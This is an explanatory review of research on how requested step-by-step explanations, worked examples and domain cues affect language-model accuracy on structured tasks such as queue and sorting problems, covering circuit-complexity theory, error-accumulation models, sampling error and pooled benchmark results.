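# Whether requested explanations, worked examples and domain cues improve language models on structured reasoning tasks

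## Three ways to change a prompt, and the tasks they are tested on

A large language model is a computer program that takes a prompt, such as a question, a document or a set of instructions, and writes text that continues it. To get more accurate answers, people often add a request to write out the reasoning, one or more solved examples, or a few words that signal the subject or the method. Researchers have tested these additions on tasks like arithmetic and sorting, where a program can check the answer, and their results conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the original prompts, since an addition has little room to help if the prompt already supplied the same thing.

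### Why the order of writing matters

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The model never goes back to change an earlier token.

Reasoning can change a model's answer only if it comes before the answer, because the model calculates the answer from the text that precedes it. Researchers call the steps a model writes before its answer a chain of thought, whether or not anyone asked for them. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the prompting technique, tested the effect of order on two Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems,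 solved examples with the reasoning before the answer more than doubled PaLM's accuracy. Examples with the reasoning after the answer left both models about as accurate as they had been with no reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a reasoning template that otherwise helped stopped helping when the prompt required the conclusion first.

Reasoning that comes before an answer does not necessarily influence it, though. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short and checked whether the answer changed. Where it did not, they took the reasoning to be post-hoc, meaning that the model produced it after the conclusion was already inevitable. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or a version containing a planted mistake,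 and found that models often reasoned post-hoc on the tasks it tested.

The request for an explanation is in the prompt, before everything the model writes, so the words "justify your answer" might change an answer even when the justification comes last. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), researchers had models pick out evidence from a text and write an explanation in a specified language. The models picked nearly the same evidence whether the explanation came first or last (an average overlap of 0.87, where 1 means identical). The researchers argue that the language instruction affected the whole output from the start.

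All of this applies to models that write from left to right, as nearly all widely used ones do. Diffusion language models, the subject of *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), fill in a whole text over several steps, so the answer's position in the text is weaker evidence of when the model produced it.

### A task with fixed steps

In a structured procedural task, the solver follows definite steps to reach an answer that a program can check. Examples include sorting a list and pairing people from two groups by a set rule. A problem's input size is the number of items, steps or agents in it, which an experimenter can increase while keeping the rules the same.

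A small example uses a queue, which works like a line at a shop. Enqueuing a number adds it at the back, and dequeuing removes the number at the front. Suppose a queue starts empty and receives three operations: enqueue 49, enqueue 85, dequeue. After the first it holds [49], and after the second it holds [49, 85]. The dequeue removes 49, so the final queue is [85].

With 30 operations, the rules are identical and the prompt is only 27 short phrases longer. But the solver has to make 30 updates, perhaps with a dozen or more numbers in the queue at once, and losing track of a single number usually makes the final list wrong.

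*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of problem in DSR-Bench, a set of 4,140 problems on 20 data structures (standard ways of organising data in a computer). Only a completely correct final answer gets credit. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, solved 82% of the queue problems with 5 to 10 operations, 59% of those with 11 to 20, and 19% of those with 21 to 30.

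The model got those scores under one particular prompt. The researchers' default prompt included the words "No additional text needed", and the required reply format had no field for intermediate steps unless the researchers added one. They also tested five chat models with four other prompts that encouraged steps or gave examples. Averaged over all the tasks, these models scored lowest under the default prompt.

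### The baseline prompt and the three additions

The baseline prompt is the prompt before the addition under test. For the three-operation queue it might read:

> A queue is a list where "enqueue k" adds k to the back and "dequeue" removes the front item. The queue starts empty. What does it hold after enqueue 49, enqueue 85, dequeue?

Each addition changes a sentence or two. The worked example comes in two versions, which behave differently enough to keep apart.

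| Addition | Words that go into the prompt |
|---|---|
| Requested explanation | "Explain your reasoning step by step, and then give the answer." |
| Worked example with steps | "Example: enqueue 21, enqueue 3, dequeue. The queue is [21], then [21, 3], then [3]. Answer: [3]." |
| Worked example without steps | "Example: enqueue 21, enqueue 3, dequeue. Answer: [3]." |
| Domain cue | "This is a data structures problem from a computer science course." |

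A requested explanation is an instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. It makes room for written steps but adds no information about the problem's subject. A worked example is a solved problem of the same kind. It shows the form of the answer and, if it includes the steps, a method the model can copy. Otherwise, the model has to infer the method. The baseline here has no worked examples, which is called zero-shot prompting. A domain cue is wording that signals the subject, setting, role or method without solving any part of the problem, such as "You are an expert programmer".

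A domain cue gives less help than an algorithm description or a hint that reveals part of the answer, though the three are easy to confuse. An algorithm description puts the full procedure into the prompt, as text or pseudocode: start with an empty list, take the operations in order, append on each enqueue, delete the first entry on each dequeue, and report the list at the end. Someone who had never heard of queues could solve the problem from that description, but being told that the problem comes from a computer science course would not help them. A hint such as "The number 49 is gone by the end" reveals part of the answer to one problem and is no use on the next, whereas a cue and an algorithm description stay true for every queue problem.

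An algorithm description adds much more information to a sorting prompt than to the queue prompt. The queue baseline already contains the rules for both operations, which are nearly the whole procedure, while a sorting prompt can specify ascending order without explaining how to sort the list.

The same procedure can also be presented in different settings. He and colleagues rewrote their queue problems as a story about children lining up at an ice cream truck, where each newcomer joins the end and the vendor serves from the front. The correct sequence of updates is the same, yet accuracy on such story versions was generally lower than on the formal ones. Some errors came from translating the story into queue operations, as models sometimes failed to treat "another child was served" as a dequeue. A domain cue might help with that step by pointing to the method behind the story, but it would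 not help a model that recognised the queue and then made an error at the twentieth operation.

### Models that reason without a request

Developers train ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4.1, to follow instructions and hold a conversation. These models may answer immediately or write some steps first, depending on the prompt. Reasoning models have had further training to produce long reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. OpenAI calls this text reasoning tokens and says a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them per problem. Users do not see the raw reasoning but can ask for a summary.

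Asking for an explanation gives a chat model that would otherwise answer at once a chance to work in writing, which a reasoning model has already had by the time it begins its explanation. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that the request produced modest average gains in models without built-in reasoning and only marginal gains in reasoning models, which took 20 to 80% longer to respond when asked to explain.

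Reasoning is not optional in the newest models. As of November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets its reasoning effort to "none". According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 also offer no way to turn reasoning off, and they may refuse a prompt that tries to draw their internal reasoning into the visible reply. A request for an explanation can therefore lead to a refusal, depending on its wording.

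Chat models sometimes write out reasoning steps even when told to give only the answer, so that instruction alone does not provide a clean baseline. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 openly available models for only the final answer, with any reasoning mode switched off. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and 63% of those contained at least one real step towards the answer. The researchers then built a stricter baseline by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens, which left no room for steps.

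The choice between the two baselines changed the results considerably. On 398 competition mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 percentage points over requested direct answers and by 16.0 points over forced direct answers. Most of the difference between these gains came from reasoning that the model included in its requested direct answers.

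The effect of worked examples without steps also depended on the baseline. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues put five solved problems, with answers alone, before the question. Average accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the requested baseline but 2.9 points higher than with the forced baseline. The examples cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. The models seem to have copied the short form of the examples and left out steps they would otherwise have written. The forced baseline had already ruled out those steps, so the examples could not remove them there.

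### Measuring whether an addition helped

The usual measure of an addition's effect is accuracy with the addition minus accuracy with the baseline prompt, in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% is an effect of 10 percentage points but a relative rise of 20%, so a reader needs to know which number a paper reports.

Problems that are too hard or too easy for a model can hide the effect of an addition to the prompt. On DSR-Bench's hashmap problems, which involve a table of keys and values, GPT-4.1 scored 0% at both of the longer input sizes. A harmful addition could not lower that score, and a helpful one would raise it only by producing at least one completely correct answer. Researchers call this a floor effect. The opposite, a ceiling effect, occurred when GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, solved every queue problem at all three lengths, so no addition could raise its score.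 These results don't show what an addition would do on shorter or longer inputs. Sizes with scores between these extremes are more informative, such as queues of 11 to 20 operations, on which GPT-4.1 scored 59%.

Scores also vary by chance, because fifty test problems are only a sample of those an experimenter could have generated, and another fifty would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for this sampling error. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is its typical distance from the true value.

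Suppose a model solves 50% of 50 problems with the baseline prompt, and 60% of another 50 with a worked example. The standard errors are √(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.071 and √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.071² + 0.069²) = 0.099. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95% interval, 0.194, or about 19 points. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The measured gain of 10 points is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 29. At these accuracies, a margin of 10 points would require about 190 problems per prompt, and a margin of 5 points about 750.

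Giving both prompts the same 50 problems narrows the interval, because some problems are easy with both prompts and others are hard with both. Suppose the model solves 21 problems with both prompts, 9 only with the worked example, 4 only with the baseline, and 16 with neither. The scores are again 50% and 60%, but the margin shrinks to about 14 points, which still leaves zero inside the interval.

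Repeating each problem helps less than it may seem to. Three runs on each of 50 problems produce 150 answers, but Miller warns against counting them as 150 independent results, since they cover only 50 problems.

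## Theory: what a prompt can change in a fixed model

A prompt changes only the text that a model reads and, through that text, what the model writes before its answer. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine its calculations, or the layers that each token passes through. Theoretical work gives one reason to expect large gains from having the model write out its steps, and another to expect those gains to shrink on long problems.

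### Written steps add computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the model combines information from each token and those before it (attention), then performs a small calculation on each token separately. It processes the tokens in parallel, so one layer can take in a long text at once. However, a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. A model with 40 layers that must answer immediately can therefore do roughly 40 rounds of dependent work, however many steps the problem has.

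Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more sequential computation than a single pass through its layers allows. After the model writes a token, it computes the next one by starting again at the first layer, with the earlier results available in the text. Writing a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes through the layers, one after another.

Researchers make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. Three families of circuits matter here, and in all of them the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input:

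- AC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth, however long the input, and use AND, OR and NOT gates.
- TC⁰ circuits also have a fixed depth but add gates that take a majority vote, which lets them count.
- NC¹ circuits can get deeper as the input grows, in proportion to its logarithm. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2023) applies this to evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. A transformer with fixed depth and width at most polynomial in the input size can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can if it answers without written steps. Both tasks are at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, such a transformer must fail at some input size. With written steps, a transformer of constant size can solve both tasks, and the paper's constructions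 use five layers for the expressions and four for the equations.

They also trained small transformers from scratch, some on solutions with steps and some on bare answers. Three-layer models that wrote steps were nearly perfect on the arithmetic, the equations and two further tasks. Models with three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, and did worse as the problems grew.

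*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general construction. A transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep, by writing T tokens, each giving the output of one gate, in order. For each new token, attention fetches the two values that feed the next gate, and the layer's calculation combines them.

Li and colleagues tested whether written steps help only because they put more information into the training data. Their task chained together many rearrangements of five items. Only the models that wrote out the intermediate results did it well. Models that had to answer directly failed even when they received all the intermediate results as extra training targets. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing among five options.

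What a transformer can compute also depends on how many steps it writes, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight at most, and they found no concrete problem where it helps. If the steps grow in proportion to the input, a transformer can imitate any machine that reads symbols one by one and keeps track of a fixed set of states. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. This suggests that a request to "explain briefly" would help little, since a two-sentence explanation is about as long for 200 items as for 10.

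Some of these results are proved outright, and others depend on a separation between circuit families that nobody has proved:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A fixed-depth transformer that stores numbers with a fixed number of digits cannot tell at once whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s | Proved |
| It can do so if it writes a step for each symbol | Proved, by construction |
| A fixed-depth transformer whose digits grow slowly with the input cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions or chain rearrangements at once | Holds if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
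| With polynomially many steps, a transformer solves exactly the problems in P | Proved, for idealised attention and slightly modified layers |

Researchers widely expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ. But it is still open whether TC⁰ contains all of P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. If it did, the claim in the third row would not hold.

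Many tasks that people solve step by step do not need steps in this sense. If no dequeue is attempted on an empty queue, the final queue is the list of enqueued numbers with one removed from the front for each dequeue. Finding it takes counting, which a TC⁰ circuit can do. Sorting has a similar shortcut, because an item's place in the sorted list is the number of smaller items plus one. The circuit argument therefore does not explain why GPT-4.1 solved only 19% of the longest queue problems under a prompt that discouraged steps. The model had either not learned the shallow method or did not apply it reliably.

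These theorems concern what some choice of weights could do at some unspecified input size. They do not cover which prompts get a trained model to write steps, a question that Feng and colleagues explicitly set aside. They are relevant to requesting an explanation only where the model would otherwise answer at once. The content of the written steps matters as well as their length. Li and colleagues point to a test by Wei and colleagues in which a model wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning, which added length but recorded no intermediate results, and did no better than when it answered directly.

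### Errors accumulate over long tasks

A model with room for 200 steps still has to get all 200 right. Let p be its per-step accuracy, the probability that it carries out one step correctly given that the steps before it were correct. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of getting two right is p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and for N steps

accuracy = p^N.

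The 50% horizon is the number of steps N at which p^N falls to 0.5. Taking logarithms gives N = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 34 steps for p = 0.98 and about 69 for p = 0.99.

Suppose that an addition to the prompt raises per-step accuracy from 98% to 99%. It has halved the error rate and doubled the horizon, which is a substantial improvement. What an experimenter sees depends on the size of the test problems:

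| Steps | Accuracy at p = 0.98 | Accuracy at p = 0.99 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 9 |
| 34 | 50% | 71% | 21 |
| 69 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 12 |
| 500 | 0% | 1% | 1 |

The same prompt looks mildly useful at 10 steps, very useful at 69 and worthless at 500. An experimenter with 50 problems per prompt could easily miss the gain at 10 steps. At 200 steps the improved model still fails about seven times in eight. To solve half of those problems, it would need a per-step error rate of about 0.35%, nearly six times lower than the original 2%.

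The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark fitted this formula to measured scores. The formula is a convenient summary, but its central assumption is doubtful because a language model's errors are not independent.

If steps are not independent, accuracy can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. If per-step accuracy is 0.99 on half the problems and 0.97 on the other half, the average is 0.98, for which the formula predicts 1.8% at 200 steps. The true figure would be 6.8%, almost all of it from the easier half. Accuracy may instead fall below the prediction if later steps are harder than earlier ones, because the model has more text to search and more items to track. GPT-4.1's queue scores look more like this second case. It solved 59% of problems with 11 to 20 operations, which at the middle of that range implies a per-step accuracy of about 96.6%. The formula then predicts about 42% for 21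 to 30 operations, but the model solved only 19%.

### A model of errors that are not independent

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that the independent-error formula fits their data poorly, and they propose a replacement. They write c for the size of the task and build the formula on four assumptions:

1. For a given task and prompt, the large model behaves like a small transformer whose weights are slightly off from those of a perfect solver.
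2. The model writes a wrong token when the gap between its internal output and the perfect solver's exceeds a threshold.
3. The largest gap in a run has q separate components, and across all possible inputs each follows a bell curve centred on zero.
4. The width of that bell curve grows in proportion to c, because stray attention to irrelevant tokens adds up over a longer text.

Accuracy is then the probability that the largest gap stays under the threshold:

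accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version, which together give the probability that a sum of q squared bell-curve terms stays below a limit. r measures noise, and q can be read as the number of plausible ways to go wrong. The curve differs in shape from p^N, staying very close to 100% at small sizes, dropping once c gets near 1/√r, and falling as c^−q at large sizes, eventually more slowly than p^N. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the flat start to the model having to pick a definite token at every step, which removes small internal errors before they can spread.

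The formula was tested on three 2025 reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of small linear calculations, a dynamic programming problem, Tower of Hanoi, three kinds of addition, and multiplication by 7869. Every prompt contained a worked example of the output format.

For four of the tasks, including multiplication and one kind of addition, the prompt also spelled out a method. The dynamic programming task was to find the subsequence with the largest sum among those with no neighbouring elements, and the prompt included complete pseudocode. The Tower of Hanoi prompt gave a rule for reading each move off the binary form of its number. Accuracy still fell along the predicted curve as problem size increased. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that the models were accumulating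 small errors, since the models did not have to work out a method. Neither dynamic programming nor Tower of Hanoi was tested without the procedure, so these two tests do not measure how much it helped.

The exception was plain addition of two numbers, where Flash and DeepSeek R1 followed the curve but Pro's scores did not fit it at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for different lengths, which would break the first assumption, so they wrote a prompt that forced one method. It told the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse the two lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, carry, reverse the result and join it into a number, printing the output of every step. It also avoided the word "addition" to discourage the model from falling back on what it had learned in training. Under this prompt, all three models fitted the curve.

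The published values of r and q for each task also show where each fitted curve crosses 50%, which is the counterpart of the 50% horizon. The figures below come from solving the formula for that point, with rounding:

| Task (unit of size) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (items) | 66 | 72 | 170 |
| Dynamic programming, with pseudocode (items) | 90 | 55 | 85 |
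| Tower of Hanoi, with the move rule (moves) | 69 | 37 | 130 |
| Addition, plain request (digits) | 20 | 19 | no fit |
| Addition, set digit procedure (digits) | 27 | 36 | 46 |
| Multiplication, standard method (digits) | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Multiplication through polynomials (digits) | 17 | not tested | not tested |

The set procedure moved the crossing point for addition from 20 to 27 digits in Flash and from 19 to 36 in DeepSeek R1. For multiplication, the standard prompt already told the model to multiply by one digit at a time and add up the results. An alternative prompt had Flash multiply the numbers as polynomials, which labelled each digit with its place. Flash's crossing point roughly doubled, putting it ahead of Pro using the standard prompt. Raju and Netrapalli credit the labels, and they may be right, but the polynomial prompt also made the model print more intermediate results and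 told it to check its conversions. In every case, accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

A worked example added less. In some of the plain addition runs, the example contained a typo, and Flash and Pro scored about the same with it as without it. Both models had presumably learned to add during training, so they could learn only the answer format from the example.

The good fits support the shape of the curve more strongly than they support the mechanism. The formula fits equally well on average if the bell curve's width grows with the square root of c instead of with c, so the data do not settle whether stray attention errors reinforce one another or partly cancel. Two adjustable numbers per curve also give the formula a lot of freedom to match the data. The experiments do establish that accuracy in these models fell smoothly and predictably with size, even when the prompt contained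 the whole method.

### How long a prompt has to be

The results so far concern what the model writes. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the prompt, in particular its length compared with the length of the answer. A hard prompt is ordinary text, rather than numbers that an optimiser feeds straight into the network. They measure success by the probability that a fixed transformer writes a given reference answer.

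They proved different things for three ranges of length:

- **Short prompts**, whose length grows more slowly than the answer's (like its square root, say), make almost no difference to the average probability per token once the answer is long enough. Attention spreads over all the text so far, and the prompt's share of it shrinks as the answer grows.
- **Long prompts**, whose length grows much faster than the answer's, drown out the question. Two questions of the same length that end in the same token then get nearly the same answer.
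- **Prompts in proportion to the answer** can escape both problems, although the proof covers only some specially built transformers.

A counting argument supports the first result. There are far fewer short texts than long ones, so for any fixed model there are long answers that no short prompt can make it produce reliably.

Yu and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question, so no polynomial-time method can always decide correctly unless P equals NP. According to their last theorem, a prompt tuned on sample problems is guaranteed to do as well on new problems, whatever the model, only if the number of samples is at least roughly proportional to the prompt's length.

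The theorem on short prompts does not rule out a benefit from "think step by step", because it concerns the average effect over a long answer whose wording is given in advance. A request for steps mostly affects the first few tokens, where a chat model either states an answer or begins a solution. After that, the model builds on its own text. Yu and colleagues accept that short prompts can influence the beginning of a reply, but say the influence then fades.

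They ran a small test on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The short prompt was "Please provide a strict proof step by step". The matched prompt was different for every problem: the researchers condensed that problem's own solution to its main idea, at about a tenth of the length. The long prompt joined all 90 matched prompts together. With one attempt per problem, the four models solved:

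| Model | No prompt | Short | Matched | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The short prompt produced no gain, and with ten attempts per problem it again tied exactly with no prompt for every model. Eight exact ties are odd, because a model's replies vary by chance between runs. The lack of a gain is less odd, because the replies without the prompt must already have contained working, which left the request for steps little to add. Yu and colleagues found that the first mistake usually came later in replies with the short prompt than in replies without it.

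The gain from the matched prompt is weak evidence about the effect of length, because that prompt was also a hint that revealed the central idea of the solution. A prompt of the same length without that idea might have done nothing. The comparison between the matched and long prompts is cleaner, since the long prompt contained the same hint along with 89 irrelevant ones. Qwen-7B's drop from 42 to 30 could be due to chance with two separate samples of 90, but all four models dropped. On a problem about logarithms, one model with the long prompt used a counting technique that belonged to a different question.

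## Results pooled over many benchmarks: the value of asking for reasoning

Two papers from 2022 made asking for reasoning a standard technique. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples before each question, and adding written steps to those examples raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 18% to 57%. Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used no examples. They began the reply with "Let's think step by step" instead of "The answer is", which left no room for steps, and the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time rose from 18% to 79% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems.

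### Where the gains are

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks, although many researchers had come to expect gains on almost any kind of reasoning. They reviewed the literature and then ran their own experiments. For the review, they screened 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 separate comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it. Sprague and colleagues do not count that small difference as an improvement, because written reasoning uses more computation, and several direct answers using the same amount of computation might do as well.

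The symbolic and algorithmic group is closest to this report's structured procedural tasks. It includes sorting words, finding the shortest path through a network, and tracking objects through a series of changes.

In their own experiments, the researchers ran 14 models on 20 datasets. The baseline prompt told the model to answer immediately, and they checked that the answer came early in the reply. Asking for reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It gave little or no gain on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Adding worked examples to both prompts hardly changed which tasks benefited.

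Three categories without much formal reasoning (knowledge, common sense and "soft reasoning") gave 182 pairings of a model with a dataset. The gain from asking for reasoning passed a strict test of statistical significance in 59 of them, and 26 of those were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro, which collect exam questions from many subjects. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where either the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. This way of sorting questions is crude, since the sign may be there only because the model decided to calculate, but it picks out calculation better than MMLU's subject labels would.

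The researchers then looked for the part of a solution that written steps improve. They divided a solution into planning, which turns the question into a formal statement, and execution, which works out the answer from that statement. For a word problem the plan was a short Python program, and for a logic puzzle it was a set of logical formulas. The model wrote the plan, and execution then happened in one of three ways:

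- The model gave the answer straight after the plan.
- The model worked through the plan in writing and then answered.
- Software ran the plan: a Python interpreter for mathematics, an automated theorem prover for logic.

On many datasets, having the model write a plan and then answer immediately did not capture most of the gain from chain of thought. Having it work through the plan in writing did much better, especially in mathematics. Running the plan through software did better still in most cases, even though a plan the software could not read counted as wrong, or as a random guess on multiple-choice questions.

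Structured procedural tasks are almost entirely execution. In a queue problem, for example, the list of operations is already the plan, and the difficulty is in carrying it out. These results therefore give good reason to expect a large gain when a model writes out its steps instead of answering at once, and a larger gain when it can run code.

A 2026 replication found the same division between tasks. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, registered the hypotheses publicly, after seeing a few early results, and tested three chat models from 2024. The direct answers had a hard limit on length, 32 tokens for most benchmarks. The table shows the gain from chain of thought in percentage points:

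| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (school science) | HumanEval (writing code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +68.0 | +67.5 | +4.6 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +59.9 | +58.6 | +2.5 | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | +53.9 | +55.4 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +23.2 |

The gains on ARC-Challenge may be near zero because the questions need no chain of dependent steps, or because the models saw them in training, since they answered 82% to 95% correctly without any reasoning. HumanEval differs from the other benchmarks in its baseline as well as its results. A Python function does not fit into 32 tokens, so Kurtulush allowed 256, which is enough for the model to work through the problem in its "direct" answer.

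Ariel and colleagues included newer models in their November 2026 study and got a similar result outside mathematics. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain from step-by-step prompting was 0.7 points.

### Right on average and right every time

Meincke and colleagues measured the effect of asking for reasoning on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked every model each question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step.

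Among the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy most in Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7). GPT-4o-mini gained least, and its 4.4-point gain could be due to chance. When the researchers counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all 25 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gained 10.1 points and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but the other three models did worse with the step-by-step prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points.

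Average accuracy can rise while perfect consistency falls, because a model that rarely errs on a question can still err at least once in 25 attempts. For example, a model answering directly might always get 50 of 100 questions right and always miss the other 50, scoring 50% on both measures. With reasoning, it might get 60 questions right 98% of the time and always miss the other 40. Its average would rise to 59%, but its chance of answering any one of those 60 questions correctly 25 times in a row would be 0.98²⁵, or 60%, so it would be perfect on only about 36 questions. Meincke and colleagues suggest that reasoning similarly helped with hard questions but introduced occasional errors on easy ones.

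Step-by-step requests to these models also took 35% to 600% longer than direct ones, or an extra 5 to 15 seconds.

Another prompt didn't say whether to reason and didn't require an answer format. Most replies to it included some short reasoning anyway, and asking models that did this to think step by step made little difference. Much of the measured gain therefore came from models doing worse when told not to reason.

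The three reasoning models benefited even less. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose share of questions answered correctly in all 25 attempts also fell by 13.1 points. Asking for reasoning added 10 to 20 seconds per question.

GPQA questions are short and test knowledge as well as reasoning. An experimenter can't make one longer while keeping its rules the same, as is possible with a procedural task. The findings about consistency and about reasoning models may carry over to procedural tasks with large inputs, but the size of the gain probably does not.

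### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

Psychologists have found several tasks that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of them for language models, and reasoning caused clear losses on three. GPT-4o's results on those three were:

| Task | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a string of letters follows a hidden pattern | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
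| Finding the same person among five similar faces | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learning the labels of ten vehicles, with exceptions to the obvious rule | 2.9 passes through the list | 12.5 passes through the list |

In the letter task, the model saw 15 strings generated by an artificial grammar and judged whether a new string followed the same grammar. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the other models lost between 2 and 9 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not lose any. The paper's best-known number, a loss of 36.3 points, compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview (57.7%) with direct answers from GPT-4o (94.0%) on a subset of the problems. Because these are two different models, the number does not measure the effect of asking either one to reason.

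The vehicle task shows most clearly how reasoning can mislead. One feature predicted a vehicle's label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. The models received feedback after every guess, and the full history stayed in the prompt, so they only had to look up the plate. Answering directly, GPT-4o labelled the whole list correctly by the second or third pass. With reasoning it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% feature. Liu and colleagues think that reasoning biased the model towards the general rule and away from the exact record in its prompt. When they told the models explicitly to match licence plates, reasoning did as well as answering directly, so the loss came from the method that the models wrote out by default.

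For the letters and faces, they suggest that words convey the relevant information poorly. A person may recognise a pattern or a face without being able to describe it, and a model that first writes a description may then rely on the description.

The remaining three tasks gave mixed results. On judging whether two statements contradict each other, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus mostly lost a few points. On choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features, reasoning helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10 to 14 points, since the problem amounts to adding up scores. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning there because it often failed to give an answer. Reasoning made no significant difference for any model on a puzzle about tilting cups of water.

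Liu and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected some losses, so the results don't show how common such losses are. They also compared their 50 measured effects with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues. They drew 50 of those comparisons at random 100,000 times, and no draw had an average loss as large as theirs.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models short records of play in chess, poker, dice and blackjack and asked them to work out the rules. Some rules were normal and others were invented, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models recovered over 90% of the normal rules. On one invented chess rule, chat models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 55% to 65% of the time, while reasoning models succeeded less than 25% of the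 time.

This comparison is also between different models, and size may explain part of the gap, because the reasoning group included two 32-billion-parameter models, which are small compared with the chat models. GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule matched the true one.

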